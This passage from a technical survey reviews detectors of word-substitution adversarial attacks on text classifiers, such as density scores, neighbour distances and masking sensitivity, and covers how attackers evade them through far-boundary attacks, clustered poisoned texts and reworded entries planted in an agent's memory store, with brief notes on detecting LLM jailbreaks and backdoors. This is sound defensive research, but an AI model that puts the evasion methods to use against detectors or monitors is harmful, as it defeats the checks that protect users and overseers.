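To test RTD-Guard's choice of tokens, Zhu and colleagues compared it with GradMask, a detector that masks the words with the largest gradients, which are the words the victim model's prediction is most sensitive to. Masking more tokens lowered GradMask's F1, mainly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's results stayed level or improved. GradMask worked best with one masked token against most attacks and two against TF-adj, compared with five for RTD-Guard.

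Their explanation is convincing. In a clean review, the words that carry the opinion, such as "wonderful", affect the prediction most, and masking several of them changes it. The tokens that look most like replacements in clean text tend to be names, rare terms and connecting words, which a sentiment classifier can usually do without. They add that an attack changes the predicted label, so the defender computes gradients for the wrong label, while the attacker chose the words for their effect on the correct one.

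They compare how well the two systems detect attacked texts, but do not report what share of the replaced words each one finds. The evidence for the claim that the discriminator locates these words better is therefore indirect.

Masking a fixed number of tokens could also be a problem in short texts. Five tokens are about 3% of a median IMDb review and 11% of a median AG News item, but nearly a third of a 16-word SST-2 sentence. Masking that much of a clean sentence could easily remove its only opinion word. Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on AG News, IMDb and Yelp (median length 152 words), so their results don't show how well it works on single sentences. They also note that it needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text.

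### Large language models

A large language model could in principle read a text and identify replaced words. A search for 2025 and 2026 work found no tests of this, only studies of related problems. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses large language models to write altered texts that mislead other language models, and *S-GBT* (2026) concerns certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no substitution from a permitted set can change a classifier's answer.

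In all its published tests, RTD-Guard protects a fine-tuned BERT. Protecting a large generative model would require some changes. Such a model may have no mask token, though the ablation suggests that deleting the suspicious words would work nearly as well. The lack of a confidence score could be a greater obstacle, because RTD-Guard needs a probability for the predicted class before and after masking, and the classifiers that *From Insight to Exploit* attacks give their answers in words.

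## How probable the hidden representation is

DISP and RTD-Guard look for odd words. A feature-density detector instead compares the victim classifier's vector for the whole text with those of training texts from the predicted class, so it doesn't need to find the odd words. If an attacker has used a few strange synonyms to make the classifier label a favourable review "negative", the review's vector may lie outside the region occupied by ordinary negative reviews.

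The usual measure is the Gaussian score. For a vector of 768 numbers, each class's covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate, and small errors in the matrix can make the score unreliable.

### Why the plain Gaussian is fragile

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the directions in which the training texts vary:

$$d^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{768} \frac{\Delta_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

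where $\Delta_j$ is the text's offset from the class mean in direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$, an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, is the variance of the training texts in that direction. Yoo and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalues for BERT and RoBERTa were around $10^{-12}$, possibly because many of the 768 numbers are redundant. An offset of 0.001 in such a direction adds $10^{-6}/10^{-12}$, or a million, to $d^2$. If the Gaussian fits, a typical text's total is about 768, so one meaningless direction can outweigh all the others.

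Yoo and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 16,384 samples still left a relative error of about 0.001 in the estimated mean. They calculate that an error of this size could grow to the order of $10^9$. This is a worst case, because the sampling error of the mean is normally also tiny where the texts hardly vary. The plain Gaussian still detected attacks on BERT with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95 on IMDb. On Yelp, however, its AUROC was only about 0.67 with BERT, compared with roughly 0.95 with RoBERTa, and a user could not have predicted this difference from the two models.

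Outliers in the training texts cause a separate problem. When Yoo and colleagues plotted BERT's vectors for SST-2 in two dimensions, a few texts were in the wrong class's cluster, and many others were further from the centre than a Gaussian distribution would predict.

A small example shows the damage. Suppose a class has eight training texts at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ and $(\pm 3, \pm 1)$. Their mean is $(0,0)$ and their variances are 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. A suspicious text at $(0,4)$ is at Mahalanobis distance 4, while the training text at $(3,-1)$ is at distance 1.7. Adding one stray training text at $(0,9)$ moves the mean to $(0,1)$ and changes the covariance matrix:

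$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 4.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 8.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The suspicious text is now at distance $(4-1)/\sqrt{8.9} \approx 1.0$ and the training text at 1.6, so one outlier has made the suspicious text look more typical than the training text.

### Robust density estimation

Yoo and colleagues designed robust density estimation (RDE) to deal with both problems. It has five steps:

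1. Run 8,000 training texts through the victim and keep the output of its last attention layer, just before the final classification layer.
2. Reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 100 with kernel PCA.
3. Estimate each class's mean and covariance with the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which ignores outliers.
4. For a new text, find the class $\hat{y}$ that the victim predicts, reduce the text's vector in the same way to $t$, and compute the likelihood $\mathcal{N}(t \mid \mu_{\hat{y}}, \Sigma_{\hat{y}})$.
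5. Flag the text if this likelihood is below a threshold.

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the others, including those with variances near $10^{-12}$. Kernel PCA does the same after mapping the vectors into a larger space where curved patterns can become straight. It never has to compute that mapping, only a kernel, which measures how close two vectors are. RDE uses

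$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert z - z' \rVert^2\right), \qquad t_p(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i^{(p)}\, k(z, z_i).$$

Here $t_p$ is the text's $p$-th new coordinate, $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, the $z_i$ are the training vectors, and the weights $\alpha^{(p)}$ come from the $p$-th largest eigenvalue of the table of kernel values between training texts. The formula leaves out a centring step. For 8,000 texts the table has 64 million entries, which is why RDE doesn't use the whole training set.

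MCD then looks for the most compact group of texts in each class. Among all subsets $H$ containing a fraction $h$ of the class's $N$ texts, it chooses

$$H^* = \arg\min_{|H| = hN} \det \Sigma_H,$$

and takes the mean and covariance from that subset. The determinant grows with the volume of the ellipsoid around the texts. In the example above, it is 39.5 for all nine texts. Leaving out the stray text reduces it to 5, while leaving out any other text keeps it above 34, so MCD with eight of the nine texts would discard the stray one.

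RDE uses the default $h = (N+P+1)/2N$, where $P$ is the number of dimensions. For a class of 4,000 texts in 100 dimensions, that is 51%. There are too many subsets to try them all, so RDE uses an iterative search to find a good one. Fitting the whole detector takes about 25 seconds.

RDE therefore assumes that each class has one roughly elliptical core and that an attacked text lies outside the core of the class the model now assigns it to.

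### What each step adds

Yoo and colleagues tested the plain Gaussian, the Gaussian after kernel PCA, and the full method. The table gives their BERT results as AUROC followed by TPR at 10% FPR.

| Dataset | Attack | Plain Gaussian | With kernel PCA | With kernel PCA and MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 0.945, 86.3% | 0.968, 96.3% | 0.977, 96.6% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 0.924, 75.7% | 0.946, 86.9% | 0.952, 87.8% |
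| IMDb | BAE | 0.937, 81.8% | 0.958, 92.5% | 0.969, 93.8% |
| IMDb | TF-adj | 0.953, 88.3% | 0.976, 98.2% | 0.987, 98.8% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 0.935, 77.8% | 0.971, 96.2% | 0.969, 95.8% |
| AG News | PWWS | 0.920, 70.4% | 0.956, 89.8% | 0.954, 88.7% |
| AG News | BAE | 0.928, 72.7% | 0.962, 93.2% | 0.969, 96.6% |
| AG News | TF-adj | 0.920, 71.0% | 0.960, 96.6% | 0.975, 98.2% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.798, 33.3% | 0.863, 61.3% | 0.877, 66.1% |
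| SST-2 | PWWS | 0.784, 23.2% | 0.846, 46.6% | 0.866, 54.3% |
| SST-2 | BAE | 0.768, 32.6% | 0.806, 45.4% | 0.810, 48.0% |

Across these eleven tests and the same eleven with RoBERTa, kernel PCA raised the AUROC by an average of 0.033 and MCD raised it by a further 0.010. On AG News, MCD helped against BAE and TF-adj but slightly lowered the AUROC against TextFooler and PWWS with both models. The full method's largest gain was on Yelp with BERT, where the AUROC rose from about 0.67 to about 0.96.

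Removing near-zero eigenvalues explains only part of the improvement. Ordinary PCA removes them too, and on IMDb it raised the AUROC by an average of 0.007 with BERT and 0.019 with RoBERTa. Kernel PCA added another 0.015 with BERT and 0.016 with RoBERTa. So the curved structure of the data seems to matter about as much as numerical stability for RoBERTa, and more for BERT.

RDE had a higher AUROC than GPT-2 perplexity, FGWS and the plain Gaussian in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The exception was PWWS against BERT on SST-2, where FGWS scored 0.867 and RDE 0.866. The gap was larger at 10% FPR, where FGWS detected 79.9% of the attacks and RDE 54.3%. FGWS had a higher TPR than RDE in five of the 30 combinations. All five used PWWS, whose WordNet synonyms suit FGWS well.

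The results on stricter attacks are more impressive. Against TF-adj on IMDb with BERT, RDE caught 98.8% of adversarial texts, while FGWS caught 72.6%, presumably because a substitute doesn't have to be rare to move a text out of its cluster. Short sentences remain difficult for RDE, which missed about half of BAE's attacks on SST-2.

### Counting instead of fitting an ellipsoid

Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, avoid the covariance matrix altogether. Their detector, LAROUSSE, cuts the space in two with a flat boundary and counts what share of the predicted class's training texts falls on the same side as the new text. It repeats this along 10,000 random directions, using 32 training texts for each, and averages the shares. The result is the halfspace-mass depth:

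$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{z_i \in H\}\right],$$

where $H$ is the side that contains $z$. If texts and cuts are spread evenly along a line, a text in the middle shares its side with three-quarters of the others on average, and a text at the end with half. The method assumes only that attacked texts lie towards the outside of the class, whatever its shape.

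Colombo and colleagues tested nine attacks, including some that misspell words instead of replacing them, on IMDb, AG News and SST-2. The FPR column gives the share of clean texts that the detector flags when it catches 90% of attacks.

| Score | Vector used | BERT: AUROC | BERT: FPR | RoBERTa: AUROC | RoBERTa: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Last hidden layer | 0.888 | 49.7% | 0.899 | 44.1% |
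| Mahalanobis | Class scores | 0.901 | 32.3% | 0.900 | 31.9% |
| Halfspace-mass | Last hidden layer | 0.920 | 32.1% | 0.934 | 29.0% |
| Halfspace-mass | Class scores | 0.919 | 35.8% | 0.928 | 32.1% |

Halfspace-mass depth is better than the Mahalanobis distance when both use the last hidden layer. But with BERT, applying the Mahalanobis distance to the victim model's raw class scores, which the model turns into probabilities, removes nearly all of the gap in false alarms. The Mahalanobis baseline also omits kernel PCA and MCD, so the comparison doesn't show that LAROUSSE is better than the full RDE. Even the best result has a false alarm rate of 29% on clean texts.

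### Distances to neighbouring texts

A class may not form a single cluster, so *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) compares a text only with its nearest neighbours.

Their first detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which earlier researchers had applied to attacked images. If $F(r)$ is the share of other texts within distance $r$, then

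$$\text{LID}(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

When $F(r)$ grows like $r^m$, the LID is $m$, which is 2 for points spread evenly over a plane and 3 for points filling a room. In practice, the detector estimates it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest texts:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The LID estimate is 1.7 for neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 12.5 for neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. The higher value is typical of a text whose neighbours are all far away and in much the same direction. Doubling every distance does not change the estimate, because LID depends only on how the distances compare with one another.

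Liu and colleagues calculate the LID at each of BERT's twelve layers. They then train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate attacked from clean texts using these twelve numbers. They assume that attacked texts have unusual neighbourhoods but use the training data to determine at which layers.

Their second detector, multi-distance representation ensemble (MDRE), makes a more specific assumption. It assumes that texts with the same predicted label lie on one surface, and that an attack moves a text off its own surface towards another. The attacked text should then be unusually far from the nearest training text that shares its new label. MDRE measures this distance with four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART) and feeds the four distances to a logistic regression.

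Both detectors need attacked texts for training, unlike RDE and LAROUSSE. Liu and colleagues tested them on a faster version of the Genetic attack against BERT, using IMDb and MultiNLI. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and the classifier has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. They report accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | IMDb | MultiNLI |
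|---|---|---|
| LID | 84.1% | 58.5% |
| MDRE | 75.6% | 63.2% |
| FGWS | 79.6% | 61.3% |
| DISP | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| Language-model probability | 49.7% | 47.1% |

On word-level attacks, each of Liu and colleagues' two methods is best on one dataset and falls behind both FGWS and DISP on the other, although they say that both methods outperform the others. The ensemble also adds little. On IMDb, BERT's distance alone gave 75.4%, and on MultiNLI, BART's alone gave 63.7%, slightly more than all four together.

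By their figures, a simpler detector would have done better. RoBERTa correctly labelled 87.1% of the attacked IMDb reviews, all of which BERT got wrong, and 95.3% of ordinary reviews. Flagging every review on which the two models disagree would therefore have been at least 91% accurate. An attacker could search for words that fool both models, but the LID test didn't include an attacker who adapts either.

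### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded a text's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. In 2023, Omar and Sukthankar, in *Text-Defend*, proposed it for cleaning training data that an attacker may have contaminated. Let $D_k(Y)$ be the distance from $Y$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $L_k(X)$ be the set of $X$'s $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

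$$R_k(X,Y) = \max\{\text{dist}(X,Y),\, D_k(Y)\}, \qquad A_k(X) = \operatorname*{mean}_{Y \in L_k(X)} R_k(X,Y),$$

$$\text{LOF}_k(X) = \operatorname*{mean}_{Y \in L_k(X)} \frac{A_k(X)}{A_k(Y)}.$$

An ordinary text has an LOF near 1. If a text's average distance $A_k$ is 3 and each of its neighbours has an average of 1, its LOF is 3. Because LOF compares a text only with its neighbours, a class can have dense and sparse regions without every text in a sparse region looking suspicious.

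LOF relies on attacked texts being isolated, so an attacker could defeat it by producing clusters of them, as Omar and Sukthankar point out. Their detector uses 20 neighbours, so a few dozen similar attacked texts could make one another look normal. This is a real danger when the attacked texts are already in the data.

*Text-Defend* applies kernel PCA first and reports, for example, an AUROC of 0.918 for LOF against the Genetic attack on Yelp with BERT, compared with 0.879 for FGWS. However, its results table isn't usable as evidence. Of the table's 27 figures for BERT on AG News, 24 are identical to figures that Yoo and colleagues had published for BERT on IMDb. In Yoo and colleagues' results, the numbers that *Text-Defend* lists under "LOF" are for the plain Gaussian, those it lists under "DISP" are for GPT-2 perplexity, and the attacks are TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. Another part of the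 table, for a convolutional network, repeats all eighteen of the perplexity and FGWS figures for BERT on SST-2. *Text-Defend* does not explain the matches.

The reported threshold is also puzzling. Omar and Sukthankar give 0.5 as the best value, but ordinary texts have a local outlier factor (LOF) near 1, so this threshold would flag nearly everything. LOF may work for detecting replaced words, but that still needs a proper test.

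### Shifted texts and the choice of layer

These scores make no reference to words, so they apply just as well to a text from another source. Yoo and colleagues adapted the Gaussian score from a 2018 image method designed for both out-of-distribution inputs and attacks. If a news item lies outside both clusters of a film-review classifier, RDE will flag it without modification. But the user can't tell from the likelihood alone whether the text is an attacked review or comes from another source.

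Whether the detector flags word substitutions or text from another domain depends largely on the layer it uses. RDE uses the last hidden layer, where Chiang and Lee usually found attacked texts easiest to detect. At that layer, a detector fitted to film reviews could miss a restaurant review full of praise. The same Gaussian fitted at an early layer would probably flag the restaurant review but miss most word substitutions.

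Kernel PCA maps all texts that are very far from the training texts to nearly the same point, because their kernel values with the training texts are all close to zero. Whether RDE flags them depends on where that point lies relative to the predicted class. Yoo and colleagues tested RDE only on attacks, so their results don't show whether it flags very distant texts.

The LID detector uses all twelve layers and could in principle respond to both departures. However, its logistic regression learns from attacked texts, so it may give little weight to the layers where a change of source shows. Shift can also cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues took their clean MultiNLI texts from sources that were not in the training data, and they partly blame this for the low accuracies on MultiNLI. That seems plausible, but MultiNLI is also a different task from IMDb, so the drop could have other causes.

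### Hidden states in recent work

A search found no detector from 2025 or 2026 that fits a density to hidden representations to catch word substitutions. Zhu and colleagues rely on a replaced-token discriminator instead, and *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) measures how far a text's vector moves when the detector masks important words. The later method most similar to RDE seems to be CASN (2023). According to *RedHerring Attack* (2025), CASN follows the gradient of the data density over several iterations and compares how attacked and normal texts behave.

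Researchers have instead applied these scores to large language models, mostly to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits Gaussians to the hidden states of harmless and malicious examples at eight selected layers. To keep the covariance matrices stable, it applies PCA first, much as RDE does, and also uses shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) uses LID to detect adversarial prompts.

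The choice of layer matters in these models too. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), role-play jailbreaks stood out most at layers 3 to 12, plainly worded harmful requests at layers 12 to 23, and backdoors in late layers. The paper's detector therefore combines Mahalanobis scores from every layer. None of this work measures how well such scores detect a few replaced words.

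*MEMSAD* (2026) gives a reason to expect difficulty with some of them. It concerns AI agents that look up stored texts, and attackers who plant harmful texts in that store. If an encoder places any text within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the same text with one word swapped for a synonym, then $r$ swaps can change its anomaly score $s$ by no more than

$$|s(c') - s(c)| \le r\,\varepsilon.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is very small, the attacker can reword a planted text freely without changing its score much. In one test, the detector caught none of the reworded texts. Adding a comparison of letter sequences raised the detection rate to 40%.

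An attack on a classifier has to move the text's vector far enough to change the label, and RDE detects that movement. Replacing "offers" with "proffers" doesn't have to change the label, so the review's vector may stay among those of other positive reviews, where a density score at the last layer has almost nothing to detect.

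## Watching how the classifier reacts to a second edit

Some detectors edit the input text and measure how far the classifier's output or hidden representation moves. Because attacks such as TextFooler stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes, an attacked text usually ends up just across the decision boundary. The hypothesis is that a small second edit will move such a text a long way, perhaps back over the boundary, while a similar edit will barely affect a clean text.

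*ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which BERT classified a Yelp review containing "the Steelers still rock" with 100% confidence. When "rock" was changed to "trembles", BERT gave the opposite answer with only 57% confidence. Suppose a second edit lowers the log-odds of the predicted class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1. Confidence of 57% then drops to 33%, so the answer changes back, whereas confidence of 99% drops only to 97%.

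In this calculation, the second edit shifts the log-odds of both texts equally, and the attacked text reacts more only because it starts near the boundary. An attacked text could also react more because its log-odds are less stable. Most detectors in this family do not separate the two effects. The distinction matters because an attacker can change the starting point by continuing the search.

### Removing each word in turn

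Mosca and colleagues' detector, which did much better than FGWS against BAE, uses a score called word-level differential reaction (WDR). It replaces each word $x_i$ in turn with an "unknown" marker and looks at the classifier's raw class scores, or logits. If $y^*$ is the class predicted for the full text and $f(x \setminus x_i)_y$ is the logit of class $y$ without the word, then

$$\text{WDR}(x_i) = f(x \setminus x_i)_{y^*} - \max_{y \neq y^*} f(x \setminus x_i)_y.$$

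This value is the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class, measured after a word is removed. A negative value means that removing the word changes the prediction. Mosca and colleagues illustrate it with a negative IMDb review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen". An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which made the classifier label the review positive.

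| Word removed | Lead in the original review | Lead in the attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

With two classes, a lead of 4.02 corresponds to 98% confidence, so this attacked review is not especially close to the boundary. Yet removing the harmless word "absolutely" reduced its lead by 3.23, compared with 0.03 for the original review. The attacked text is less stable here, but this is only one example, and Mosca and colleagues chose it to explain their method.

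The detector sorts a text's scores and passes them to XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 clean IMDb reviews and 1,500 that PWWS had attacked, with DistilBERT as the model under attack, then used it on other attacks and other data without retraining. On IMDb, its F1 was 92.1% against PWWS, 94.2% against TextFooler and 88.0% against BAE. On AG News, it was 93.1% against PWWS and 81.0% against BAE. WDR beat FGWS in 23 of 28 tests, which included tests of a second detector trained on AG News. WDR has an advantage against BAE because it responds to a word's effect on the answer, regardless of how common the word is.

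WDR was much weaker on the short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, with an F1 of 74.1% against PWWS and 68.5% against BAE. It caught 82.2% of BAE's attacks there, but that rate and the F1 together imply that it also flagged at least two-fifths of the clean reviews. Mosca and colleagues point out that a short review may contain only a few words that matter for the prediction. Removing one of them can change the prediction just as removing an attacker's substitute can.

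The detector also needs a lot of computation. It has to run the classifier once for the full text and once for every word, or 162 times for a median IMDb review.

### Cheaper second edits

Gradients can reduce this computation, because one backward pass through the network computes them for all the words at once. *GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) states that its detector, which masks only the words with the largest gradients, takes at most about as much computation as one ordinary run of the classifier and one backward pass. But the defender needs access to the classifier's internals, while WDR needs only the class scores.

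In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly reduce the computation needed by a detector that masks each word and has a masked language model fill the gap. They assume that attacked texts lie outside the region of normal language, so masking and refilling affects them differently from clean texts. Many of the masked words did not help detection, so their newer version, GradMLMD, uses gradients to skip them. They report that it detects attacks as well as the earlier version with much less computation.

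Some services return only a label, with no scores or gradients. VoteTRANS, a detector that Zhu and colleagues cite as related work, needs no training and takes a vote among the labels that the classifier gives to altered versions of the text. This requires one query per version.

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) describes another voting method, which makes random substitutions. Its tests on AG News include an attacker who can also attack the detector. FGWS did poorly against this attacker, possibly because the search could use common words. The voting method did better, and the proposed explanation is that its random substitutions change with each query, which makes it harder for a search to find a successful attack.

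UAPAD, which Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, introduced, needs only two runs. Its second edit doesn't change any words. Instead, it adds a fixed vector $\delta$ to the numbers that represent the input, and flags the text if the label changes:

$$f(x) \neq f(x + w\,\delta), \qquad w = 0.5.$$

The vector $\delta$ is a universal adversarial perturbation, meaning that the same $\delta$ changes the classifier's answer on most inputs when it is strong enough. At the lower strength $w$, it should change the answer mainly for texts that are already close to the boundary. Gao and colleagues compute $\delta$ without the classifier's training data. They take texts from an unrelated dataset, adjust the texts' vectors until the classifier is at least 85% confident about them, and then search for the $\delta$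 of fixed length that most increases the classifier's errors.

On successful attacks by TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack, UAPAD was right 94% to 96% of the time on AG News, 83% to 87% on SST-2 and 81% to 84% on IMDb. Gao and colleagues conclude that it beats most earlier detectors, but their comparison figures seem to contain copying errors. For instance, in the tests that include failed attacks, five of the six figures for RDE are the same on SST-2 as on IMDb.

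UAPAD uses the same $\delta$ for every text. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, look for the worst disturbance to each text separately. If $L(x)$ is the classifier's loss, which is low when it is confident in the label it has predicted, the sharpness around a text can be written as

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta) - L(x),$$

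the largest rise in loss within a small distance $\varepsilon$. An attacked text should have a high value, because a short step is enough to undermine the new label. Finding that step takes an optimisation for every text, and each round of it requires a forward and a backward pass.

### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

The detectors so far all measure the classifier's output. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, which Tuck and Verma published at the AAAI conference in 2026, measures how far the hidden representation moves. The method has four steps:

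1. Run the text $T$ through the classifier and average the last-layer vectors of its tokens to get a single vector $e(T)$.
2. Rank the words by importance. The importance of word $k$ is the total length of the loss gradients for its tokens, $\alpha_k = \sum_{j \in S_k} \lVert \nabla_{e_j} \ell \rVert$, where $S_k$ is the set of tokens that make up the word, $e_j$ is the input vector of token $j$, and $\ell$ is the loss for the predicted class.
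3. Take the 20 most important words and mask each one separately. If $\tilde{e}_k$ is the text's vector with word $k$ masked, the word's sensitivity is the cosine distance
$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e(T)\cdot\tilde{e}_k}{\lVert e(T)\rVert\,\lVert\tilde{e}_k\rVert}.$$
4. List the sensitivities and importances in the order of the text, with zeros for the other words, and pass them to a BiLSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in both directions and decides whether the text was attacked.

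This takes 21 forward passes through the classifier and one backward pass. Masking five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking fifty, so six forward passes would usually be enough.

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related model, with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and an attack that misspells words. On average, the classifier reacted 1.89 times as strongly to masking a word in an attacked text as in a clean one. When gradients were used to choose which words to mask, mean sensitivity was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones. In about one experiment in nine, attacked texts were no more sensitive than clean ones.

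The ratio hardly depended on which words GPS masked: it was 1.93 when they were chosen by gradient and 1.88 when they were chosen at random. If only the attacker's substitutes were sensitive, random choice should have given a clearly lower ratio, at least in long reviews, where 20 words are a small share of the text. Tuck and Verma conclude that instability is a property of attacked texts in general. That fits the example from Mosca and colleagues, where even "absolutely" had a large effect, but it undercuts the GPS paper's other claim, that replaced words are disproportionately sensitive compared with naturally important ones.

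The choice of words affected detection. The table gives accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, listing RoBERTa's result before DeBERTa's. It leaves out the misspelling attack.

| Dataset | Attack | GPS, words chosen by gradient | GPS, random words | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 0.887, 0.884 | 0.775, 0.798 | 0.874, 0.832 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 0.845, 0.839 | 0.717, 0.729 | 0.837, 0.786 |
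| IMDb | TextFooler | 0.919, 0.859 | 0.846, 0.731 | 0.888, 0.800 |
| IMDb | BERT-Attack | 0.845, 0.755 | 0.741, 0.606 | 0.873, 0.797 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 0.899, 0.917 | 0.774, 0.771 | 0.912, 0.911 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 0.836, 0.870 | 0.694, 0.772 | 0.910, 0.905 |

GPS reached 85% accuracy against BERT-Attack in only one of six tests, although Tuck and Verma describe it as more than 85% accurate. Over all twelve tests, GPS averaged 86.3% and the sharpness detector 86.0%, so the two are about equally accurate at detecting replaced words.

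Gradient ranking helps a lot, even though random words give nearly the same sensitivity ratio. Tuck and Verma attribute this benefit to the ranking's ability to find the replaced words. On Yelp with RoBERTa, the 20 top-ranked words included over 80% of the replaced ones when the attack had changed six words or fewer. Rankings that placed the replaced words higher were also associated with better detection on AG News and Yelp, but not on IMDb.

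Another possible reason is that the BiLSTM is learning to recognise low confidence from the importance scores, which it receives along with the sensitivities. For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. This factor is 0.43 for a text at 57% confidence and 0.01 for one at 99%. Random selection gives every chosen word an importance of 1, which removes this information about confidence. The GPS paper doesn't test this explanation.

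GPS detects attacks missing from its training data fairly well, provided they are similar to the attack it was trained on. When trained on TextFooler, it had an F1 of 0.904 on TextFooler and 0.839 on BERT-Attack. When trained on the attack that misspells words, its F1 on BERT-Attack was only 0.649. GPS also generalized better to a new dataset than the sharpness detector did. Moving from Yelp to IMDb lowered the F1 of GPS from 0.883 to 0.878, while the sharpness detector's F1 fell from 0.913 to 0.755.

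Tuck and Verma call GPS attack-agnostic, which is too generous. For each combination of dataset, attack and victim model, they generated 5,000 labelled texts, half of them attacked, to train and validate the BiLSTM. A defender would have to produce similar examples and would also need the classifier's gradients, although Tuck and Verma suggest that another model's gradients could be used instead.

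### Attacks that keep going

An attacker who wants to avoid the boundary only has to change the stopping rule. Yin and colleagues continued each attack until the classifier was confident in its wrong answer:

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x), \qquad p\big(f(x^*) \mid x^*\big) \ge \epsilon.$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.9 on SST-2, Yelp and AG News and call the results far-boundary examples. In the review about the Steelers, changing "still" to "again" in addition to changing "rock" to "trembles" raised the confidence in the wrong answer from 57% to 95%.

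This extra confidence has only small drawbacks for the attacker. On those three datasets, TextFooler needed only 4% to 14% more queries than before, and its success rate fell by at most four percentage points. Human judges scored how well the edits preserved meaning, giving these attacks 3.90 out of 5 on SST-2 and 4.08 on Yelp, compared with 3.96 and 4.11 for ordinary attacks.

The table shows the percentage of attacks on BERT that each detector caught at 10% FPR, with ordinary attacks before the arrow and far-boundary ones after it.

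| Detector | SST-2, TextFooler | AG News, TextFooler | Yelp, TextFooler | SST-2, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 64.0 → 31.2 | 95.2 → 82.0 | 73.9 → 66.0 | 45.1 → 12.8 |
| RDE | 62.9 → 31.9 | 96.0 → 71.9 | 72.0 → 31.5 | 44.2 → 19.5 |
| FGWS | 62.9 → 61.8 | 83.0 → 84.8 | 67.1 → 72.2 | 37.6 → 20.4 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 31.2 → 41.9 | 76.1 → 83.3 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 19.7 → 26.0 |
| ADDMU | 67.1 → 62.0 | 99.2 → 97.5 | 78.7 → 72.8 | 45.9 → 51.4 |

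RDE caught about half as many far-boundary attacks as ordinary ones on SST-2 and fewer than half as many on Yelp, so a large part of its earlier success came from texts near the boundary. Perplexity caught more far-boundary attacks than ordinary ones, presumably because the longer search replaces more words. Yin and colleagues say that FGWS also remains effective, which is true against TextFooler but not against BAE on SST-2.

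They also say, wrongly, that existing detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They compare F1 scores with 50%, the score from flagging half of all texts at random. At a 10% false positive rate, random flagging catches 10% of attacks and has an F1 of about 17%, while RDE's F1 on SST-2 was 45.0%. RDE's AUROC there fell only from 0.865 to 0.815, which reflects little of the drop in detection but is still far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

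The far-boundary test could also have been harder, since an attacker could presumably set $\epsilon$ to 0.99. Maximum probability still caught 82% of TextFooler's far-boundary attacks on AG News at 10% FPR, so the classifier gave those texts lower confidence than about nine in ten clean ones.

### How ADDMU measures uncertainty

ADDMU, Yin and colleagues' own detector, assumes that a classifier can give a high probability to an attacked text and still be unreliable on it. It disturbs the classifier as well as the text. For the first measure, model uncertainty, it runs the classifier $N_m = 10$ times with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the network's units in each run. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $i$ in run $j$, $\bar{p}_i$ its average and $C$ the number of classes, then

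$$\text{MU}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{N_m}\sum_{j=1}^{N_m}(p_{ij}-\bar{p}_i)^2.$$

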